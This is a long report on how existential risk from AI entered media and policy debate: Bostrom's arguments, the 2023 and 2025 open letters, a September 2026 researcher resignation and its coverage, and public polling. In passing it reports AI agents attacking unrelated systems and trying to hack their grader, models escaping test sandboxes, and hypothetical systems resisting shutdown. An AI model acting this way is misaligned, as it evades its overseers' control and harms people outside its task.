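# Existential Risk from AI in Public and Media Debate, and Its Effect on Policy

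## What the claim is and how it entered public debate

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. For decades, mainly a small circle of mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists discussed the idea. Since 2023 it has reached front pages, opinion polls and parliaments, largely because well-known scientists and the heads of AI companies began to raise it in public. Researchers still disagree about whether the danger is real, and those who think it is disagree about what to do.

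In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically" curtail its potential. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes a shorter definition by Toby Ord, another philosopher: "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." Bostrom's examples of horrors that don't qualify are a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A world in which people permanently lost all say over the future could qualify even if nobody died. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves points out that humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe,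 so the catastrophe lies in dying out early.

### The argument

The argument that AI poses an existential risk has three steps. First, companies build systems that surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks, which this report calls "superintelligence". Second, the goals those systems pursue do not reliably match the ones people intended, because developers shape a system's behaviour through training and cannot simply write its aims into it. Third, people can no longer correct, stop or direct the systems, which is called loss of control.

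Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known argument for why a mismatch of goals between AI and humans would be deadly and not merely a nuisance. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, identifies three premises. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's capability does not determine its goals, so a highly intelligent system may not be benevolent. The second is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. For example, a machine whose only task is to prove theorems still has a reason to acquire more computers and to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't prove theorems while it is off. The third premise is that a superintelligence could take control of any resource on Earth, including people.

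*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers in the debate reason, identified the misaligned-superintelligence argument 14 times among 12 speakers. Four speakers used a version that depends less on the system's goals, in which people cannot control or bargain with a vastly more intelligent entity because it can predict and exploit them. Proof that developers can give a system the right goals would answer the first version but leave much of the second unanswered.

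Philosophical critics object most strongly to the step from an AI having "some other goal" to its seizing power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences of instrumental convergence and concludes that none establishes a thesis strong enough for the argument. The argument must show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, which is much harder than showing that power is useful for many purposes.

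Experiments have not settled the matter either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of properties that would make loss of control possible, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. The researchers judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that there is evidence for it, but mostly from artificial settings that may not carry over to real use. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the danger, so the modest verdict does not look like advocacy. However, the review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and the researchers warn that such evidence lags behind the newest models.

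*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. In one, AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to restrain them. In the other, people passively cede control. Governments and firms hand over one decision after another until nobody can take them back.

Misuse is a separate route to catastrophe from this chain and doesn't require an AI system to have mistaken goals. For example, a terrorist could ask a system for help in making a deadly pathogen, and the system could do exactly as asked. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists malicious use as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside competitive races, careless organisations and "rogue AIs". The two routes need different remedies. Restricting access to the most dangerous systems helps against terrorists, but it does little if the developer loses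 control of a system.

### Possible, probable, near

Public debate often conflates the claims that an AI catastrophe is possible, that it is probable, and that it is near. Showing that it is possible requires a coherent route to disaster with no step known to be impossible. To show that it is probable, one must also estimate how likely each step is given the ones before it, and multiply those estimates. If each of three steps has a 50 percent chance, the whole chain has about a 12 percent chance; at 90 percent each, it has about a 73 percent chance. Two people can therefore accept the same argument and still disagree widely about how probable a catastrophe is. Whether it is near is a separate question that depends on how fast the technology advances.

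Much of the disagreement comes from people answering one claim with evidence about another. In May 2023 the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose described sceptics who thought AI "still too immature to pose an existential threat" (Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). That objection is about how soon AI could become a threat. It weakens as systems improve, and it doesn't address whether AI could ever become one. Another mistake is to hear "plausible" as "likely", which is why Uuk and colleagues state that their verdict is not a probability estimate. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of outcomes such as extinction, the kind of estimate now known as p(doom). Someone who accepts that number thinks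 catastrophe is unlikely but may still consider it the most important problem in the world.

### From specialist papers to open letters

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the first step of the argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good's paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Later writers built instead on his proviso about control, and Bostrom's 2014 book made it the main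 subject.

ChatGPT brought the argument to a mass audience. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and by January 2023 more than 100 million people were using it, as Murray (2023) recounts. In February a Microsoft chatbot told Roose, a technology journalist, to leave his wife. Three months later, Roose reported the extinction statement.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They gave several reasons, asking in one paragraph whether machines should flood the news with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, and whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace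 us." The first footnote cites work by Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who became a prominent critic of extinction talk. Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed, and the total eventually passed 31,000, but few signatures came from the leading laboratories. The laboratories did not pause, as Semafor reported in *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025).

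A second, far shorter document followed that spring. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of AI laboratories signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors from Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Meta's leaders did not sign, and neither did Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist and the third winner of that Turing Award.

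Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies, and that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He said many researchers had voiced such fears only in private. According to its preamble, the statement was also meant to create "common knowledge", so that each worried expert could see how many others were worried and know that everyone else could see it too. Its brevity left it vague, because signatories agreed that the risk was real enough to deserve priority but took no position on its probability, its date or any law.

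In 2025 the claims became more specific. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, and several co-authors published "AI 2027", a dated scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. It has two endings, and in one of them the AI systems kill humanity. This made the nearness of the danger central to the claim. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that building a superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They are nearly certain of this outcome if such a system is built, but they don't say when it would happen.

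Then on 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day, and the institute's list later showed 134,015. They included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, Prince Harry and Hinton. The signatories named in the institute's announcement do not include the company heads who had agreed in 2023 that the risk deserved priority (Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

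### The camps

By the time of a new round of warnings in September 2026, the argument no longer had just two sides. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. Four positions recur in the debate.

Some people want development slowed or banned. Their main argument is that a fatal mistake with superintelligence allows no second attempt, so developers cannot rely on the usual method of building, failing and repairing. They need not demand perfect safety. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, an essay supporting the 2025 call, asks for a risk that is "Not zero, but far lower" than today's. Russell, who signed the call, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

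The heads of the leading laboratories want to keep developing AI, with safeguards. In 2023 Altman supported government licences for makers of the largest models and proposed an international safety agency. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers in front. To opponents this looks like racing towards a danger while warning of it. One can also favour safety work without accepting the extinction argument, and the psychologist Steven Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in this way (Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). A few weeks earlier, the blogger Scott Alexander had challenged Pinker's reasons for thinking AI less dangerous (Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*).

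A third group sees present harms as the urgent problem, including biased decisions, fraud, misinformation and lost jobs. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support, and little attention to the power of large technology companies. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care before the technology was ready. Some in this group also believe that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, a view called the distraction hypothesis. People can worry about both extinction and present harms, and in 2023 Hendrycks called for action on both.

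Others see regulation as the greater danger. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. David Sacks, whom McQue lists as the White House's "AI and crypto czar", has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that favour it over smaller rivals. People with this view also fear that strict domestic rules would let China take the lead in AI. The argument against regulation is strongest against rules that only large firms can afford to follow, but it does not by itself show that the danger from AI is small.

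### From warning to policy

Three ideas from media studies help trace what happens to a warning after it is issued. The first, agenda-setting, is the influence of news coverage on which issues people and officials consider important. If every news bulletin leads with AI for a month, viewers become more likely to name AI as a pressing problem, even if no report has changed their opinion of it.

Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out more than others. In an experiment on framing, Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others five about its immediate harms, and others five about its benefits. All three sets covered the same technology, but someone who read only one set would get a different idea of the subject from someone who read another.

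Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems a person cares about, which is separate from what they believe about it. A tenant may sincerely tell a pollster that AI could well end humanity, but that belief puts very little pressure on politicians if the tenant answers "rent" when asked what the government should deal with first.

A warning can reach policymakers without first changing public opinion. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, echoed the one-sentence statement before the European Parliament in September 2023, less than four months after it was published. Public opinion may have had little to do with that. A warning that works through public opinion can fail at more points. Experts or company heads issue it, news outlets select and frame it, people come to believe or doubt it, some rank it among the most important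 problems, and governments respond with hearings, bills, summits and agencies, or do nothing.

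## How warnings of extinction become news

Most warnings that AI could end humanity never reach a general newspaper. Those that do tend to come from someone who has worked inside a leading laboratory, and coverage is more likely if that person has given something up to speak or offers a number that fits in a headline. Other people then have to repeat the warning, first colleagues who can vouch for it and eventually television presenters and celebrities. All of this happened within a few days in September 2026.

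### The week of 8 September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted at length from another post, in which he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." He denied that this was marketing, saying that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

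Coxon arranged some of the coverage in advance by giving the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*.

Evan Hubinger replied less than an hour and a half after Coxon's post. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Editors could have treated Coxon's post as one employee's grievance until a senior scientist still at the company confirmed its central claim and put a probability on it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which collected the posts two days later, shows 40.2 million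 views for Hubinger's reply and 24.1 million for the Coxon post that the reply quoted. By Wednesday morning the trade press was reporting the two together, as in Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

Over the next day more researchers joined in. Joe Benton, who works on safety at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years (Newport quotes the post with dismay in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*). Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that the sentiment was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that thinking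 about how to stop AI from killing everyone had "literally" been his day job.

Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment, probably gave the most informative of these warnings, because he had been relatively optimistic. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. He now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), and was returning to OpenAI in a safety role.

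Television picked up the story on Wednesday. Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that today's models scared him less than AI being used to make itself more intelligent. On the BBC's Newsnight, Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 percent chance of extinction a reasonable estimate. The American public broadcaster PBS interviewed a Wall Street Journal reporter for the News Hour segment *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), so broadcasters were also drawing on one newspaper's reporting. The wire services covered the story too, and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) placed Coxon in a line of earlier warnings from inside and outside the industry. By then his resignation post had more than 110 million views, and he had a Wikipedia article.

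On Thursday afternoon the count passed 150 million. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, a commentary for Fortune, Forlini (2026) describes how the news reached people who don't follow technology. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. In a group chat of reporters, none of whom cover AI, an arts journalist asked Forlini for her thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Forlini, who had covered AI every day, had never seen a warning get that far.

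Anthropic responded publicly by pointing to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen protection (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). This doesn't quite address Hubinger's point, because he had himself said that the risk from current models was low, and tests of current models are not a plan for superintelligence. Others rejected the warning outright, including a Pentagon official who dismissed it as a "doom loop" (The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*).

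The story changed again on Saturday 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. But Amodei worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

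His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access of the kind an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
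3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the replies to the essay came within nine hours. Elon Musk quoted it an hour after it appeared, with the words "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and in an interview released the same day he said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the details needed working through "but the direction is correct".

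Berkowitz called it perhaps "the day AI changed", but the endorsements were weaker than that suggests. Musk's was three words long, and Hassabis left the details open. David Sacks, the former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. By the following Wednesday the differences were clearer. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that OpenAI had also committed to outside evaluators and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Altman said progress would still be rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be".

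In five days, the subject had moved from human extinction to office passes for outside evaluators. Amodei gave a time range for only one danger, a takeover of the internet, which would be a disaster but far less severe than human extinction. Berkowitz nevertheless included it among "doom scenarios" and gave the early end of Amodei's range, "as soon as six months from now".

### The price he paid and the number that travelled

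Coxon's credibility rested partly on what he had given up. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is a good answer to the suspicion that he had a financial motive, though he still held shares in his previous employer, OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is evidence that he was sincere, but it can't show that his belief was true.

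Four months is also a short time for judging how a company behaves. In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The post had said flatly that neither company was acting responsibly. The two statements are consistent if the race itself counts as irresponsible, which seems to be what he meant, but surely far fewer people saw the interview than the post.

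Other insiders offered weaker evidence that they were sincere. Drake Thomas, of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asked whether they would still give up their equity once Anthropic's planned public share sale brought in billions.

A specific number also makes a warning easier to repeat. About three hours after Hubinger gave a figure of "more than 10 percent", Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his own probability of "literal extinction", but that humanity would be quite lucky to find a safe path at the current pace. Zeteo's collection shows 506,000 views for Wolfe's post, about one-eightieth of Hubinger's. Wolfe doesn't lead an alignment team and he posted later, so the missing figure cannot explain the whole gap.

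Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, but outsiders hear it as a safety alarm. The article compares it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison captures how the number sounds, but it also makes the number look firmer than it is, because aircraft engineers can work from test results and past flights, while there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count.

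Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) prints that remark beside his own estimate of 10 to 20 percent. The same article gives the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun thinks the outcome much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Lists of this kind also mix different events. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans, but Amodei's 25 percent was for things going "really, really badly", which could fall far short of extinction. Listing them together in a news story makes them look like competing estimates of the same thing.

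### Hinton in 2023, and whether the audience was ready

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, aged 75, after a decade there. Neuron Makers' *The Warning* recounts that in late April he had what he called an awkward telephone conversation with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. On 1 May the New York Times published an interview with him. He had left to speak freely about the risks, and he no longer believed that general AI was decades away. He said he consoled himself about his life's work with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

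Hinton had far higher standing as an insider than Coxon. He had shared the Turing Award and helped invent the methods he was now warning about, whereas few people outside two companies had heard of Coxon before September. But support for Hinton came more slowly. The best-known collective support for his view, the one-sentence statement on extinction, appeared four weeks after the interview, while Hubinger backed Coxon in less than ninety minutes. Hinton also gave no well-known estimate of the risk when he left. Lichtenberg places his estimate of 10 to 20 percent in the 2023 interview, but it dates from later. Hinton's departure still remained a point of reference for years, and it is too early to say whether Coxon's will.

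News of later resignations spread less widely. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", which drew roughly a million views in two days. Lichtenberg, who compiled these figures, points out that more senior people than Coxon had said much the same thing at least four times since 2023. A view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and one person can account for several, but the gap between a million and 150 million is too wide for that to matter much. Since the message had barely changed, the difference must come from the messenger, the publicity or the audience.

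Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter on the field, argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that Coxon's resignation spread fear of AI because the public had become more receptive to warnings. For years, he writes, warnings about AI risk had drawn little public response. He attributes the change during 2026 to the Hugging Face incident and to breakthroughs such as OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and had long resisted mathematicians. In his account, people outside the industry had begun to think that they should perhaps care about AI when Coxon resigned, with no idea of what would follow.

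The failures of Leike and Sharma fit this account, since both came before the incident. Coxon's own explanation fits too. He told Wired that his success was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the recent cases of AI systems escaping from sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers test them. Forlini similarly argues that an escaped agent that hacks a real website gives people something definite to picture, and she notes that a human who did the same would have committed a crime.

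*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warned that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. By then, Lichtenberg writes, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment. If existing public concern were enough to turn a warning into major news, this statement should have had an effect comparable to that of Coxon's post, but it did not. Concern may still have been growing, since the evaluation group METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident only on 26 August, two weeks before Coxon's post. A better explanation is that the statement was less suited to becoming news. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and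 governance tools", but it named no culprit and gave no odds, and nobody had resigned over it.

Lambert's other cause, the breakthroughs, has less support. Neither Coxon nor Forlini mentions mathematics when explaining the reaction, and a theorem about fluids is unlikely to frighten a general audience.

Lichtenberg stresses a rival explanation, the backlash against data centres, the vast buildings full of computers that AI depends on. Several polling organisations found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. People who already resent an industry may be quicker to pass on bad news about it. But people can be angry about their power bills without fearing extinction, and the polls don't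 show that the people who shared Coxon's post disliked data centres.

Chance may largely explain why Coxon's warning reached so many people. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and keep hearing it because others find it plausible. A cascade can start from something as trivial as which accounts shared a post first. As Lichtenberg says, it can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence about whether he is right.

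All these conditions were present at once, along with a newspaper exclusive, Hubinger's number and approaching midterm elections, so their effects cannot be separated from one case. Lambert's account is plausible as far as the incident goes, and the July statement suggests that a receptive audience was not enough on its own.

### How much of the coverage is about extinction

Ordinary news coverage mentions most other kinds of AI risk more often than existential risk, although a week like this gives the impression that the press writes about little else. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted the risks mentioned in news from 27 countries into six categories. Societal risks came first, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety risks and cognitive risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental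 ones.

The average combines coverage that differs between countries and between political camps. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, compared coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and found that the press in each country prioritised different risks. Within the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets emphasised different risks and described them in politicised language.

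In *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT* (2023), Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied British headlines about AI from the first months of that year and found that impending danger was a prominent theme. This is compatible with a low rank for existential risk, because a headline can warn of danger to jobs, schools or elections without suggesting that anybody will die. The headlines also come from a period when ChatGPT was new and the first open letter was in the news.

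Until September 2026, the public debate over AI had a similar balance. Much of the backlash centred on tangible problems such as lost jobs, deepfakes and power bills, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). So existential risk can dominate coverage for a few days, but it does not do so over the long run. The three studies predate Coxon's resignation, so they cannot show whether the balance has shifted since.

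Counts like these have limits that more data would not remove. A short item on an inside page counts as much as a front-page story, and a post on X with 150 million views may not be in the sample. The ranking also depends on how reports are categorized, and a report on AI-designed pathogens could reasonably go under security or existential risk. A count of mentions also does not show whether the writer believes the claim. Gizmodo's article, with "Doomlord" in the headline, and Zeteo's list of nine alarmed experts would each add one to the total for existential risk.

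Studying the content of the news does not show how it affects readers, who choose their outlets, skip articles and argue with what they read. If existential risk filled a tenth of all AI coverage, researchers would still need surveys or experiments to find out how many readers came to believe in it, or began to worry about it more than about everyday concerns such as rent.

### Complaints about the coverage

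Some of the headlines that week were wrong. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) called Coxon a safety researcher, though he had worked on pretraining, and apparently gave him Hubinger's ten-year horizon. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* quoted him giving a deadline he did not use. He had written "by the end of the decade", which leaves about four years, and Fortune's headline said 2030. Readers who skimmed all three headlines would have seen two different dates attributed to him.

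In a subtler change, much of the coverage has headlines that present Coxon's most quoted sentence as his own forecast, when it is about what the people building AI believe. The evidence for these two claims is very different. Hubinger, Marks, Wang and Turner all confirmed that many of their colleagues hold the belief, which is about as good as evidence of this kind gets, but this doesn't show that the belief is correct. In the editors' defence, a headline has room for perhaps ten words, and Novara's article gives the sentence accurately a few lines further down.

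Forlini complained that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples, and named no project to stop and no law to pass, so he was more likely to cause anxiety than change. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Coxon, who had never claimed to be revealing a secret, replied in an interview with Time that people only needed to look at the chief executives' public statements. That is a fair reply about what insiders believe, but it does not support his charge that two named companies were behaving irresponsibly. For that charge, Forlini and Lorenz were asking for the evidence a reporter would want from any whistleblower.

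Critics also object to how heavily the press relies on people from the industry. The science writer Philip Ball argues that working in AI makes commentators less reliable, and that most of their predictions have been wrong (*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, 2026). In a second article, he calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed (*We’re all going to die, but not from AI*). In the conservative American outlet The Daily Wire, *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* (2026) complains that a "random guy" appeared as an expert on nearly every television channel, and adds that hacking a website is very different from hacking critical infrastructure.

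Lambert makes a more careful version of this objection. He thinks Coxon acted in good faith, but that many employees of the leading laboratories, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. But he concedes that these researchers have repeatedly been right about what AI would be able to do, and have forecast it better than he has. This is hard to reconcile with Ball's claim that most of the industry's predictions have failed, unless the two mean different predictions.

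The best argument for using insiders as sources is that they see things earlier. Axios points out that laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public does, and see early training results from later ones months ahead. Other people therefore can't see much of what insiders warn about. This is a good reason to ask insiders what the next systems can do, but a much weaker reason to trust their odds of extinction, which depend on politics, institutions and the behaviour of machines that don't exist yet. A news report would use each source for what they are likely to know if it quoted Hubinger on the state of alignment research and someone from outside the industry on the probability of extinction.

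The last complaint is that sources that look independent have ties to one another. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports the argument of Parker Thayer, a researcher who examined the first minutes after Coxon's post. Thayer found that people who argue for a high risk of extinction had amplified the post early, when X's algorithm is most sensitive. Many of them, he wrote, belong to the same overlapping funding networks as the AI companies. One funder, Coefficient Giving, gives away the money that Dustin Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook. Another, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is financed in part by Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Both men have invested in Anthropic. Thayer concluded that the post was the start of a sophisticated public relations operation, and *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) likewise attributes the panic to a billionaire campaign.

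The ties are real, but they don't prove there was an operation. Moskovitz and Tallinn would say they invested to help steer a company that presented itself as more careful than OpenAI. People with the same beliefs and the same funder will also repost the same things without anyone telling them to. Lambert suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups about his plans beforehand and asked them to amplify the thread, which Lambert considers normal practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher behind "AI 2027", happened to appear on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, which made it all look more orchestrated. Lambert calls it "opportunistic media coordination" and thinks nobody involved knew how far it would go.

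Readers can still reasonably expect to learn about such ties, which extend beyond the campaigners. On the Monday of that week Matt Clifford, who wrote the British government's plan for AI, said he would step down as chair of a public research agency after taking a full-time job at Anthropic. Members of Parliament had complained of a potential conflict of interest, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. The sceptics have interests as well. Musk endorsed Thayer's theory and called the affair a "psy op" about two days before he declared that Amodei was right. Ough quotes the accusation and, in eight words of the same sentence, discloses that Musk himself owns a frontier AI company.

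## What the public believes and how the question changes the answer

In 2026 surveys, most Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten human survival. Far fewer thought extinction was likely, and hardly any mentioned AI when asked to name the country's most important problem. These findings are consistent because the pollsters asked different questions.

### The polls of September 2026

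Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Seventeen percent called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20 percent called it "significant" and 26 percent moderate. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounds the 63 percent total up to "about two-thirds". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent attributed the warnings to marketing.

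The month's highest figure, 73 percent, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Roser (2026) quotes the full question in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, while 14 percent were not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all.

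Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent said humans, and 33 percent said AI agents. Many of the 73 percent may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments, so that figure is a poor measure of how many people fear loss of control.

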